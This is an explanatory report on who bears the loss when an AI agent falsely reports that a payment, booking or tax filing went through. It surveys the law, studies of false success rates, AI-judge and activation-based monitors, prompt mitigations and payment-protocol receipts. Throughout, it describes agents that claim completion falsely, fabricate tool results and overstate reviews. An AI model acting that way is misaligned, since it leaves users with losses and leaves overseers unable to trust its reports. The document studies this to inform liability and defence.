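# When an AI agent wrongly says a payment, booking or filing went through: who bears the loss

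## The problem, the parties and the kinds of loss

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. It might fill in a form, call a bank's payment service or search a hotel's reservation system. People and businesses use agents to pay, book, buy and file for them. At the end, the agent normally reports the result to whoever set the task, and sometimes the report is wrong. A false completion report is a statement by an AI agent that it has done a task when the authoritative record shows that it has not. The authoritative record is the one that settles whether the transaction took place, such as the bank's ledger, the hotel's reservation system or the tax authority's acknowledgement.

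Researchers mostly call this "false success". Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the airline's database shows no such refund. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a test of how language models report after a failure, six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses under the baseline instructions.

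Three invented cases show how the loss arises.

- **The invoice.** A small manufacturer tells its agent to pay a supplier's invoice by Friday, the last day the supply contract allows. The agent reports that the payment has gone through. The bank's ledger shows no payment, and the next week the supplier charges a late fee and threatens to end the contract.
- **The hotel room.** A traveller going to a trade fair asks for a room and gets a message confirming the booking. The clerk at the front desk finds no reservation. The hotel is full, and the few rooms left in town cost far more.
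- **The tax return.** A self-employed designer has an agent file a tax return on the due date. The agent reports that it has filed. The tax authority received nothing, and the designer finds out months later from a penalty notice.

### The parties, and whose agent it is

The manufacturer, the traveller and the designer are users because each gave an agent a task. The provider is the company that builds the agent or offers it as a service, and more than one firm may fit that description. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates the developer of the underlying model from the firms that supply the agent's tools, the platform for building it and the finished product. The counterparty is the other party to the transaction, here the supplier or the hotel. Banks and card networks move the money, and in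 the tax case a public authority keeps the record and imposes the penalty.

Who bears the loss depends most on whose agent made the false report, and almost as much on who received it. *The Agentic Economy* (2025), by Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research, distinguishes assistant agents, which act for consumers, from service agents, which businesses provide to deal with their customers. Here, the first is called a user's agent and the second a merchant's agent.

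| Whose agent | Who heard the report | Example | Who is exposed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's agent | The user | The manufacturer's assistant reports that it has paid the invoice | The manufacturer |
| User's agent | A counterparty | The same assistant emails the supplier that it has sent the money, and the supplier ships more goods | The supplier |
| Merchant's agent | The customer | The hotel's chat agent confirms a room | The traveller |
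| Merchant's agent | The customer's own agent | The hotel's agent confirms a room to the traveller's assistant, which passes the message on | The traveller |

If the hotel's agent confirmed the room, the traveller can point to a statement the hotel made to a customer. But if the traveller's own assistant made up the confirmation, the hotel said nothing and may never have heard of the traveller, who can only try to recover the loss from the assistant's provider. The manufacturer is also the victim of a false statement, but once its assistant writes to the supplier, it may be liable for one too.

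It can be hard to tell which kind of agent is involved. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* notes that a travel assistant may sit inside a hotel's website, an airline's app, an online travel agency or a credit card portal, and may act for the traveller, the platform, the hotel or some combination of them. Terms of use often state that the assistant is nobody's agent. Morgan Lewis treats such labels as relevant but not conclusive, because the service's design and what it told the consumer may also count.

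### Why this differs from the purchase nobody wanted

Most public discussion of agents and money concerns transactions that went through but weren't what the user wanted, rather than transactions that an agent wrongly reported as complete. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes an agent that was only supposed to look for a shirt under $30 but bought it. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel in Naples, Italy, and gets a nonrefundable one in Naples, Florida. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family holiday with flights on the wrong weekend, even though every payment was authorised and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

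The legal debate has focused on transactions that exist but that someone wants to undo. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* examines when an agent's mistaken purchase binds the user under US electronic transactions law, and when the user may avoid it because they had no chance to correct the error. For UK payments, Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (2026) starts with whether the payer consented.

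None of that helps the manufacturer, which wanted its payment to go through and has no payment to reverse. The shop that sold the unwanted shirt can return the buyer's money, but the manufacturer's money never left its account. It lost a supply contract, which no one can give back. Some cases involve both kinds of loss. If a booking site charges the traveller's card and never reserves the room, refund rules may recover the charge, but the traveller still has no room.

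A false completion report does harm because the user doesn't know the task is still open. Advani writes that "no one notices until downstream damage accumulates." When an agent crashes, refuses or hands over to a person, the user learns that the task isn't done, often with time to do it another way. After a false report, the user has no reason to try again, and the deadline passes.

*EVRA Corp. v. Swiss Bank Corp* (1982), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, illustrates why it matters that a payer knows a payment has failed. In April 1973 a Chicago scrap-metal dealer, Hyman-Michaels, asked its bank to wire $27,000 for the hire of a ship. A Swiss bank further along the chain lost the telex message. Charter rates had doubled since the parties fixed the price, and the shipowner, who wanted to get out of the contract, cancelled for non-payment. The arbitrators who upheld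 the cancellation thought Hyman-Michaels blameless up to the morning it learned that the money had not arrived. They faulted it for what happened next, because it could have ordered a duplicate payment or sent a banker's cheque by hand, and did neither. A payer who receives a false completion report does not get the chance to correct the failure until somebody, usually the creditor, complains.

### What the loss consists of

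The court in that case divided the losses from a failed transfer into direct and consequential loss. Direct loss is the money itself or the interest on it, together with any fee for the transfer. Hyman-Michaels had none. Consequential loss is the further loss that results from the failure. Here it came to $2.1 million, of which about $16,000 was arbitration expenses and the rest was profits the dealer would have made by hiring the ship out at the new rates. The trial judge awarded that sum, but the Seventh Circuit reversed the award, largely because the Swiss bank had no way of knowing that one modest payment could lead to such a large loss. When a completion report is false, the direct loss is often close to nothing, and the large losses are consequential, the kind courts are most reluctant to award.

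Reliance loss, which cuts across that division, is what someone loses by acting, or failing to act, because they believed a false statement. Measuring it means asking where that person would stand if nobody had made the statement. Christopher Rivers, a member of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, applied this measure in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, and Rivers awarded him the difference of C$650.88. The case is similar to a false completion report but not an example of one, because the chatbot misstated a rule and did not claim to have done anything.

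The natural way to measure the loss from a false completion report is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had honestly reported the failure. Suppose the designer's agent first tried to file two minutes before midnight, when the tax authority's site was down. With an honest report, the designer would still have missed the deadline, but the return would probably have been one day late instead of several months late. The reliance loss is whatever those extra months added to the bill. If the traveller had learned on Monday that the booking had failed, they could have taken another room at Monday's price. Their loss is the difference between that price and the front-desk price on the night, plus the taxi across town. Morgan Lewis lists replacement lodging, ground transport and incidental expenses among the costs that booking terms should address, and remarks that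 a refund is little comfort when the replacement costs three times as much.

In these cases, the agent fails to complete a task and then reports that it succeeded. The two failures can cause different losses, and a claim over one does not necessarily cover the other. A provider that never promised a payment would go through may still have trouble justifying its agent's false report that it did.

### What each branch of law does

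Under agency law, what an agent says and does within its authority binds the principal who appointed it. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because agency law deals with legal persons and a program is not one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, says in its July 2026 statement of English law that, for the same reason, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee (summarised in Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). The useful concept is attribution, which means treating what a program did or said as the act or statement of a person or company. In the Taskforce's view, liability for a false statement may arise where a person or company adopted, authorised or held out the AI's words as its own (reported in SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*).

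Contract and tort law cover the remaining cases. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, observed in *Lecture III* of *The Common Law* (1881) that the parties' agreement more or less fixes liability in contract, while liability in tort does not depend on the wrongdoer having agreed to bear the loss. Contractual liability therefore depends on what the provider promised the user, or the hotel its guest, and as a rule only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The supplier, for example, cannot sue on the manufacturer's terms with its software company. A claimant in tort does not need a contract with the defendant, but has to prove more. In negligence, the most common tort, the claimant must show a duty to take care, a failure to take it, and a loss that the failure caused and that was not too remote. The law of misrepresentation, which covers false statements of fact that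 cause loss to someone who relies on them, draws on both contract and tort and distinguishes fraudulent, negligent and innocent statements.

Consumer law adds duties that a business owes to individuals whatever its terms say, including a duty not to mislead, and public authorities can enforce them. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK regulator, the CMA, states that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This is largely compatible with the Taskforce's view on vicarious liability, because consumer duties fall on the business directly and nobody has to treat the program as a wrongdoer. The guidance covers businesses dealing with their customers, so it helps a traveller misinformed by a hotel's agent far more than a manufacturer whose own assistant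 got it wrong.

### Where a loss falls and who repays it

Someone bears the loss before any dispute about the AI agent begins. The manufacturer owes the supplier whatever their contract says about late payment, no matter whose software failed. The tax authority sends its penalty notice to the taxpayer. To recover the loss from someone else, the person who bears it needs a defendant, a legal ground and proof, and a clause may still limit what the defendant has to pay.

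Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that under many technology agreements the business buying the agent ultimately bears the risk of the agent's actions, because suppliers typically offer the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Its example is a wrongly authorised supplier payment, but the same wording would presumably cover a payment that the agent only claimed to have made.

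No statute appears to address the false completion report directly. The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, is a pending bill about how users delegate authority to agents and what records agents must keep. Luitel notes that Google's protocol for agent payments does not decide who bears a loss either. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced model rules for consumer contracts, which are meant for legislators and are not binding. Anyone deciding a case today has to apply the general rules of agency, contract, tort and consumer protection, along with the payment, booking or tax rules that govern the transaction.

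Lawyers disagree about how well that works. The Taskforce concluded that English common law can deal with AI liability, and most lawyers in IMDA's working group thought the common law could handle many cases, though they expected claimants to struggle with proof and cost. Coyle fears that, without reform, responsibility for agents' purchases will fall systematically on users and payment firms. These views can be reconciled, because a legal system could resolve every question a false completion report raises and still leave the user with the loss in many cases.

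## How and how often agents report success that did not happen

### How a failed task becomes a report of success

To pay an invoice, the language model inside an agent writes a request, or tool call, that names an outside service and gives details such as the payee and the amount. Ordinary software runs the request and passes the reply back to the model as text. The model then writes either another tool call or a closing message to the user. That message is also predicted text, and unless a developer has built in a check, nothing compares it with the bank's ledger before the user reads it.

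The manufacturer's payment could go wrong at several points:

- The bank's service rejects the call and returns an error.
- The call times out, so the agent can't tell whether the payment went through.
- The service answers "ok" but gives no payment reference. It may only have received the request.
- The agent looks up the supplier's bank details and never sends the payment instruction.

In each of these cases, the model still has to write a closing message, which should report the failure or the uncertainty. The model makes a false completion report when it instead writes the message that would normally follow a completed payment.

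An ambiguous reply from a tool seems to be more dangerous than an outright error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for facts it could get only by calling a tool, such as an account balance or a flight's status. They set up the tool so that it never returned a usable answer. Under instructions like those a business might write, 14.1% of responses were dishonest by the researchers' definition, meaning that the model stated a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding one. The model never did this when the tool's reply had the status "error", but did so 45.3% of the time when the status was "ok" and a redaction mark replaced the value. The overall rate was about 10% under neutral instructions and about 25% under the standard instructions of CrewAI, a toolkit for building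 agents. These tools only looked things up, but an agent does the same kind of lookup when it checks whether a payment has cleared.

Sometimes the agent reports success without ever sending the request that would carry out the task. Advani found this in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, payments and email. False reports there typically followed a series of requests that read data without changing any.

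Other false reports come after an agent has done real work but not achieved the intended result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between programmers and their coding agents. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", based on check results from the old version. A booking agent could make a similar mistake by treating a card approval as confirmation of the room.

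It is less clear why models do this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training rewards the appearance of completion, because a grader may score a convincing final message above an honest admission of partial work. The paper did not test this, but it notes that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. Longer reasoning does not reliably prevent the problem. In Advani's customer-service data, the model that most often reported its failures as successes was Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to reason in its working notes that an action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had.

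### How often it happens in customer service

Advani's June 2026 count of false success reports is the closest to bookings and refunds. It uses 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer. A program then compares the final state of the system with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani automatically sorted those failures by the wording of the agent's closing message and classed 616 as false success, 753 as honest failure and 361 as unclear. In a hand check of 200 runs, human labels matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

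| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, as a share of failures | False success, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All three | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with the next booking needs the last column, calculated from Advani's counts, because the 45% figure for airlines covers only tasks that failed. A user who has just read a message reporting success needs to know what share of such messages are false. Across the three domains, that share is about 7%, assuming every successful run ended with a report of success.

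Confusing the share of failures that an agent misreports with the share of all tasks that it misreports can make the better product look worse. An agent that fails 2% of its tasks and misreports 80% of those failures sends a false report in 1.6% of tasks. An agent that fails 20% of its tasks and misreports 20% of those failures sends a false report in 4% of tasks.

In the telecom domain, the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this kind of checking may suppress false reports, but treats it as a hypothesis because the test had only one such domain, which produced just 15 cases. Models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 misreporting 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking 79%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which was also tested, are not their makers' latest models.

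Advani's figure for AppWorld is much higher, at 75.8%, but it isn't a general rate because it comes from GPT-4-era models and counts only failed runs. Advani also excluded runs that ended without any status and two agent designs that always reported success. Within AppWorld, the rate was lowest for shopping tasks, at 65.2%, perhaps because a missing order is harder to hide than an unfinished search through a music library.

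### Requests that invite a false report

*Failure-Transparent Agents*, published in September 2026, showed each model a failed tool call and asked it to answer the user anyway. The 100 tasks covered failures such as a missing attachment or a refused permission. The study used equal numbers of five kinds of prompt: neutral prompts, urgent prompts, prompts that signal an expected answer, prompts that force a choice, and prompts that press the model to conceal the failure.

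The overall rate of false success was 22.8%, but it varied widely by kind of prompt. For the three main models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3, false success reached 85% on forced-choice prompts, was also common on prompts to conceal the failure, and was close to zero on the other three kinds. Forced-choice prompts made up a fifth of the tasks, so they contributed 17 percentage points to these models' average of 28.5%. A test with fewer of them would have produced a much lower figure. The tasks also differed between kinds of prompt, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

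This fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that Gemini reported failures honestly when the tool labelled them as errors. A model usually reports a failure it can detect, unless the user pushes for a different answer. The manufacturer's plain request to pay an invoice by Friday looks like a neutral or urgent prompt. A later message demanding a yes or no on whether the supplier has received its money might be riskier.

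Smaller models do worse, even when the prompt doesn't urge them to keep going. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, on a set of tasks, many of which they had made impossible, for instance by blocking access to a file. When the prompt urged the agent not to give up, 80.9% of Qwen's runs and 57.9% of Gemma's ended in a false claim of completion. With a neutral prompt, Qwen's rate fell only to 73.6% and Gemma's didn't change. The study defines false claims broadly, including cases where an agent uses a substitute source without disclosing it. These rates show how badly a small model can behave when a task cannot be done, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

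### Longer tasks, newer models and real use

Agents also make false reports when nothing has broken and nobody has pressured them. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and checked which files each agent opened. Most of the models ran in their makers' own software, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. It explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews (35.9% of all runs) and did not mention the gap in another 27.5% of them.

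Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The models included Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, so the problem still existed in mid-2026. But the researchers designed the tasks to be tedious, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. A long file review also gives an agent far more chances to skip something than a single hotel booking.

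Evidence on payments by the newest models is more encouraging. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers with small amounts of real digital currency, then compared each agent's expense report with the payment records. Agents failed 175 of 960 runs, mostly by paying twice or paying above the listed price. Ten failures were mainly incorrect expense reports, and another 12 fell into a group that includes failed deliveries reported as received. If all 22 counted as false reports, they would make up 2.3% of runs. Runs that failed mainly for another reason may also have included false reports. The best three models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each failed one task out of 80. The test scored only one attempt per model and task, and BlockRun, the company behind it, also runs the gateway that connected the agents to the models.

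*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by the government AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, in which one task was to book and pay for flights through a web browser. Reviewers noticed mismatches between what agents claimed and what they had done, but the exercise set out to measure data leaks, not false reports.

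The only large body of evidence from real use concerns programming. Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of 435 work reports by coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. These claims include wrong totals and mistaken technical explanations, so many of them would not count as false reports of completion. A separate set contained 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

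*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved inaccurate reporting by the agent. Objections became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Some of that growth may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, where such reports are more common, since the rise was not statistically significant within either type of tool.

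The harm to programmers was usually small. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of all episodes led only to wasted effort and lost trust, and in the cases Yang and colleagues traced, resolving a disputed claim took a median of under six minutes of recorded working time. A programmer can run the code and see that it fails, but a traveller whose room was never booked finds out at the hotel's front desk. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a user noticed and complained about in the chat, so their figures leave out false reports that went unnoticed.

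### Using a second AI to catch false reports

Many companies monitor agents by having another language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five such judges with several sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65. If staff had time to review a tenth of all runs, the best judge would have shown them 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% they would have found by picking runs at random. A simple program that looked at word patterns would have shown them 72%, although half its flags would have been false alarms. The judges tended to treat confident wording as proof that the agent had done the job.

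Newer systems do much better. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the log of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Results therefore depend on the checking method as well as the model, though coding logs may also be easier to check than customer-service conversations.

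Xu and colleagues instead trained a detector on the model's internal activity while it works. The detector scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the same scale, compared with 0.84 for the best AI judge in their test. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which most businesses that rent a model from a large provider don't have.

All of these checkers work from the agent's own records. If the bank's service returned "ok" and then dropped the payment, even a checker that read the log perfectly would miss the failure.

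### What reduces the rate

Several of the research teams tried to make agents report more honestly, and the cheapest methods worked surprisingly well.

| Test | What the researchers changed | False reports before | False reports after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure-Transparent Agents*, six models | Added an instruction to be honest about failures | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| *Failure-Transparent Agents*, six models | Required a status-and-evidence format | 22.8% | 0.8% |
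| Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Required a line stating OK or FAILED before the answer | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Replaced pressure to finish with an instruction to be honest | 80.9% | 33.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Kept the pressure but made the agent review its work when the detector found a high risk | 80.9% | 19.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable because each team defined a false report differently. The status-and-evidence format makes the model fill in four fields: the status of the task, the evidence for it, any limitation and the next action. A general instruction to be honest cut Claude Sonnet 5's false-report rate from 34% to 3%, but Nemotron's only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With the four fields, no model exceeded 2%, and human raters judged 98.8% of the answers useful, up from 74.9%. The format changed several things at once, so the experiment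 can't show which change caused the improvements.

Sethi and colleagues suggest that the OK-or-FAILED line helps because it gives the model an approved way to report that a tool's reply was useless. Their other instructions told the model to check the reply but gave it no such option, and between 4.5% and 6.5% of responses were still dishonest. When the model wrote FAILED, the accompanying message was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, it made up an answer in nearly half of cases. Because software can read the line, a developer could block any message without it. An "OK" is still only the model's own account and does not prove that the bank has paid.

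Both experiments used only tools that had failed, so neither can show whether an agent under these rules would sometimes report a failure when the task had succeeded. With payments that mistake could be expensive, because a user who wrongly believes a payment failed may send it again.

### What a claimant can take from the research

In a negligence claim, a provider would now find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a false completion report. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" in its system cards, the safety documents published with each model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours. Smaller firms that build agents on these models can read the same documents.

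The research also suggests that a provider could greatly reduce the risk at little expense. Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard instructions in nine widely available toolkits for building agents covered what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding their OK-or-FAILED rule, a few lines of text, to CrewAI's instructions cut the rate of dishonest answers from 28.3% to 6.1% on the part of the test they had held back. Checking the bank's or hotel's own record costs more, but a provider that doesn't check can still require its agent to state what evidence it has.

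The numbers are much weaker as evidence of what happened in a particular case. They come mostly from simulations, and none of the studies measures how much money users lost. Rates range from 0.4% of all runs in one setting to 85% of responses in another, depending on the model, the instructions and the way a tool signals failure. A claimant who wants to show that a particular agent was unreliable would do better to have an expert test it with the model version, instructions and tools it was using when it made the false report.

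## Establishing whether the transaction took place

Before deciding who bears the loss from a false completion report, someone has to establish that the report was false by comparing the agent's exact words with the authoritative record.

One message can contain several claims, and each may have a different authoritative record. Suppose the manufacturer's agent writes that it has paid the invoice and that the supplier has the money. The manufacturer's bank can confirm that the payment left, but only the supplier's bank can confirm that it arrived. A message that the traveller's room is "booked and paid for" needs checking against both the hotel's reservation system and the card account. The designer's filing software may list the tax return as sent, but only the tax authority's acknowledgement shows that it was accepted.

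The user should look up these records directly, for instance by logging in to the bank account or phoning the hotel. Asking the agent to check again is risky because it may misread the same reply or invent a new one. Searching by amount, payee and date also helps, since the reference number in the agent's message may be wrong.

The state of the transaction when the agent made its report matters, as well as its state today. If the bank completed a payment on Friday and returned it on Tuesday, a report on Friday night that the payment had gone through was true. Computer logs often use Coordinated Universal Time, so an entry for 00:30 on Saturday may refer to Friday evening in Chicago.

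### Six possible states

| State | What the records show | Was a report of "done" false? |
|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | The agent's log has no request to pay, book or file, and the bank, hotel or authority has no entry | Yes |
| Attempted and refused | The log has an error or a decline, and the processor or authority may hold a reason code | Yes |
| Pending | The bank shows "processing", the hotel "awaiting confirmation" or the filing software "transmitted" | Usually, but it depends on the wording |
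| Authorised but not captured | The card account shows a temporary hold, and the merchant has not collected the money | Yes, if the agent said the merchant had been paid |
| Completed, then reversed | The account shows a debit and a later credit, or the hotel shows a booking and a cancellation | Not if the reversal came after the report |
| Completed twice | The records show two debits or two bookings with different references | No, but the report left out the duplicate |

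If the bank has no entry, the agent may never have sent the request, or the request may have been lost on the way. The agent's log of tool calls can show which. If the bank refused the payment, the log will normally show that the bank's service returned an error before the agent reported success. That is worse for the provider than a request that got no reply, because the agent had the correct information and reported the opposite. A declined card payment often doesn't appear on the cardholder's statement, so the user may have to ask the merchant or its payment processor, the company that handles its card payments.

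Although a card account is good evidence about the money, it is weak evidence of whether a hotel room was booked. Card payments are easy to misread because they have two stages. The card issuer first authorises the payment, which means it approves the amount and places a hold on it. The merchant collects the money later, in a step known as capture. If the merchant never captures the payment, the hold expires and the entry disappears from the account. A traveller could therefore see the hotel's name in a banking app when the hotel has no reservation. A traveller with a reservation may also see no charge, because many hotels charge nothing until the guest arrives.

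A duplicate payment often follows a timeout, when the agent gets no reply and sends the request again. The user has to get one payment back, but the supplier has been paid and has no reason to end the contract.

### Why "pending" is the hard case

An agent's wording matters most when a transaction is pending. Once the bank has accepted the instruction, the agent can truthfully say "I have submitted the payment", but "The payment has gone through" is false until the payment completes. An agent that treats a bare "ok" from the payment service as proof of payment will report completion too early.

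The user also has to decide whether to try again while the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose it is 3 p.m. on Friday and the manufacturer's bank shows the payment as "processing". If the manufacturer pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice. If it waits and the payment fails on Monday, it will have missed the deadline. The dealer in *EVRA* had an easier choice, because it knew that its first payment had not arrived.

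It is safest to ask the bank to trace or cancel the first payment before sending another. Many payment services also let software attach a unique key to each request. If the software repeats the request with the same key, the service returns the result of the first request instead of making a second payment. The key does not prevent a duplicate payment if the user pays again by another method, such as a card instead of a bank transfer.

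Evidence that a payment was pending can disappear, because a banking app may replace "processing" with "completed" or "failed" and show no history. The user should take a dated screenshot while the payment is pending and ask the bank when the status changed. Whether a payment or filing met its deadline then depends on when the law or the contract treats it as made.

### One purchase through Google's payment protocol

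Several companies have designed protocols for purchases by agents. These matter here because some produce records that the agent's language model did not write. The most detailed is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 and gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. The Alliance is using AP2 and a Mastercard system as a starting point for its own standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

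AP2 relies on digital signatures, which let anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. The protocol's two main kinds of record are mandates, which show what the user authorised, and receipts, which give a result. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among a shopping agent, a merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider such as a digital wallet, and a "trusted surface". The trusted surface is a screen where the user approves the purchase, and it is run by ordinary code instead of a language model.

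Suppose the traveller's assistant and the hotel both use AP2, and the traveller is present to approve the booking. The table follows the sample purchase in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

| Step | Signed record | Does it state the outcome? | Can the traveller see it without relying on the agent's summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The traveller asks for a room, and the agent and hotel put together an order | None | No | The traveller has only the request |
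| 2. The hotel sends the agent the room, dates and price | Checkout, signed by the hotel | No, it is an offer | Yes, at step 4 |
| 3. The agent picks a payment method from the wallet and drafts the two mandates | None yet | No | Yes, at step 4 |
| 4. The trusted surface shows the details, and the traveller approves them, for example with a fingerprint | Checkout Mandate and Payment Mandate, signed with the traveller's key | No, they are permission | Yes |
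| 5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and supplies a payment token | None required | No | Only if the wallet shows it |
| 6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel, which checks them and asks its processor to charge the card | None new | No | No |
| 7. The processor checks the Payment Mandate and returns a result to the agent, the wallet and the card network | Payment Receipt, signed by the processor | Yes, for the payment | Yes, if the wallet shows it |
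| 8. The hotel returns a result to the agent | Checkout Receipt, signed by the hotel | Yes, for the order | Only by asking the hotel |

Nothing before step 7 shows that the transaction took place. Even if the traveller has approved the booking with a fingerprint and holds two valid mandates, the agent could still fail at step 5.

In this sequence neither receipt goes straight to the traveller. The wallet has to store the Payment Receipt, so the traveller can use it to check the payment. The Checkout Receipt, which concerns the room, goes only to the agent. In AP2's older version 0.1, the sample purchase ended with the agent telling the user that the purchase was complete and passing on the receipt. The traveller's best check on the room is still to call the hotel.

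If the user will be away during the purchase, they first sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as a list of acceptable merchants and a maximum price. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a particular purchase, and the merchant and wallet check that the purchase falls within the limits. The receipts go to the same parties as before.

This version also includes a rule against paying twice. Once the agent has used an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. If no receipt arrives, the agent has to wait, and the user may miss a deadline unless the agent reports the delay.

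### What an AP2 receipt proves

A Payment Receipt contains a status, the issuer's name, the time, a payment number and a hash of the mandate. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An investigator can compute the mandate's hash again to check that the receipt belongs to this purchase. After a successful payment, the receipt may include confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. A successful Checkout Receipt includes an order number.

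A receipt's status can only be "Success" or "Error". There is no status for a payment that is pending, authorised but not captured, or later reversed, although an investigator has to consider these possibilities too.

It isn't entirely clear what "Success" means either. The documentation defines the field as the status of the payment, and under the AP2 specification receipts are returned "upon completion". But the specification also requires the processor to send a receipt once it has accepted or rejected the mandate, which could happen before any money moves. The AP2 documentation also lists generating the receipt before processing the payment among the processor's tasks, though the tasks may not be in order. A "Success" receipt might therefore mean only that the processor accepted the user's authorisation. A confirmation number from the card network would be better evidence of the charge,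 and the card issuer's record would be better still.

The signature prevents a language model from forging a valid receipt without the processor's or merchant's private key. AP2's designers assume that any model may behave as an attacker, and they require developers to prevent the agent's model from altering receipts. But the model can still write "Your room is booked" after receiving a receipt marked "Error", because the protocol doesn't control the agent's closing message. A developer could fix this easily by having ordinary code show the receipt's status and order number next to the agent's message.

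Many of the transactions that people delegate fall outside AP2. The first version supported payments that a merchant collects, such as card payments. Version 0.2 describes payments that the payer's side sends to the merchant, but the documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as future work. If the manufacturer's agent uses the bank's own service, there may be no mandate or receipt, only the bank's record. AP2 does not cover the designer's tax return, although its developers suggest that the same model of authorisation could later apply outside payments.

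### What the other systems prove

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. An investigator therefore has to find out which protocol, if any, the agent used.

OpenAI and Stripe released the **Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)** in September 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT. The agent opens a checkout on the merchant's server and completes it with a payment token. The merchant charges the card through its own processor and replies with the checkout's status. In the original version, a completed order came with an order number and a link to the merchant's order page. That version had no equivalent of AP2's signed receipt, but the link let the buyer check the merchant's own record, which is more useful than a signed receipt for most buyers.

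The **Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)** covers the wider purchase, including the basket, checkout and later order updates, and can carry AP2 mandates. UCP describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. Neither is meant to prove to the buyer that the order went through. The order updates are better evidence of that because they come from the merchant.

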